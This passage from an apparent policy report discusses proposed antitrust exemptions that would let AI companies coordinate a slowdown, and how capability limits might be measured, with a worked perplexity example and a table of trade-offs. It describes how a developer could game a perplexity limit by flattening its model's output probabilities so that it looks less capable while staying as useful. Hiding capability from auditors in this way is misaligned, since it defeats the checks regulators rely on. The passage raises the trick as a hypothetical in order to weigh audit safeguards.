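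Writers in Just Security who advised the sponsors' offices think the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies have also sought a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a request the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

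Supporters have tried several ways to get an exemption through Congress. Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar one as a House amendment, and senators at one point secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies needed an exemption.

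### How should a limit measure capability?

If companies may agree to hold models back, they need a way to decide which models.

At the end of 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested basing limits on "perplexity", while Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued that this measure misses much and is easy to game.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (strictly, one "token", which may be part of a word) and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is:

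(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

The measure is attractive to a standards body because it gives a single number, takes little computation, and does not require anyone to grade answers. Testers can use new, unpublished text that a model cannot have memorised. Companies divide text into tokens differently, but testers can correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character.

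Perplexity does not always reflect progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting a newspaper article. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model in ways that perplexity would not show.

A developer might game a perplexity test by adding a step that spreads its model's probabilities more evenly. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 80%, for a perplexity of 1.25 on that word. The added step lowers the probability to 50%, which raises the perplexity to 2. The model now looks less capable, but it may be just as useful as before because the correct word is still its first choice. Auditors could catch this particular trick if they had access to the model's inner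 workings, which is another reason the authority's rules on access would matter.

Each possible measure would burden some developers more than others.

| Measure | Falls hardest on | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Developers that improve models mainly by training them on more text | Gains from reinforcement learning, software tools or longer reasoning |
| Computing power used in training | Developers with the largest training runs | Efficient developers, and models distilled from others |
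| Tests of dangerous tasks | Small developers, which have less revenue to pay for them | Dangers that nobody has written a test for |

A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would miss more of the capable models if training became more efficient. It could also cover an inefficient developer whose model was no more dangerous than one below the threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI each know better than outsiders how their unreleased models score on these measures. Either could favour a measure because it would stop a competitor first, though there is no evidence that either did. To check, an outsider would need results for both companies' models on the same text and tasks. An authority could combine several measures so that a developer gained less from gaming one of them, but a small company would then have to pay for all the tests.
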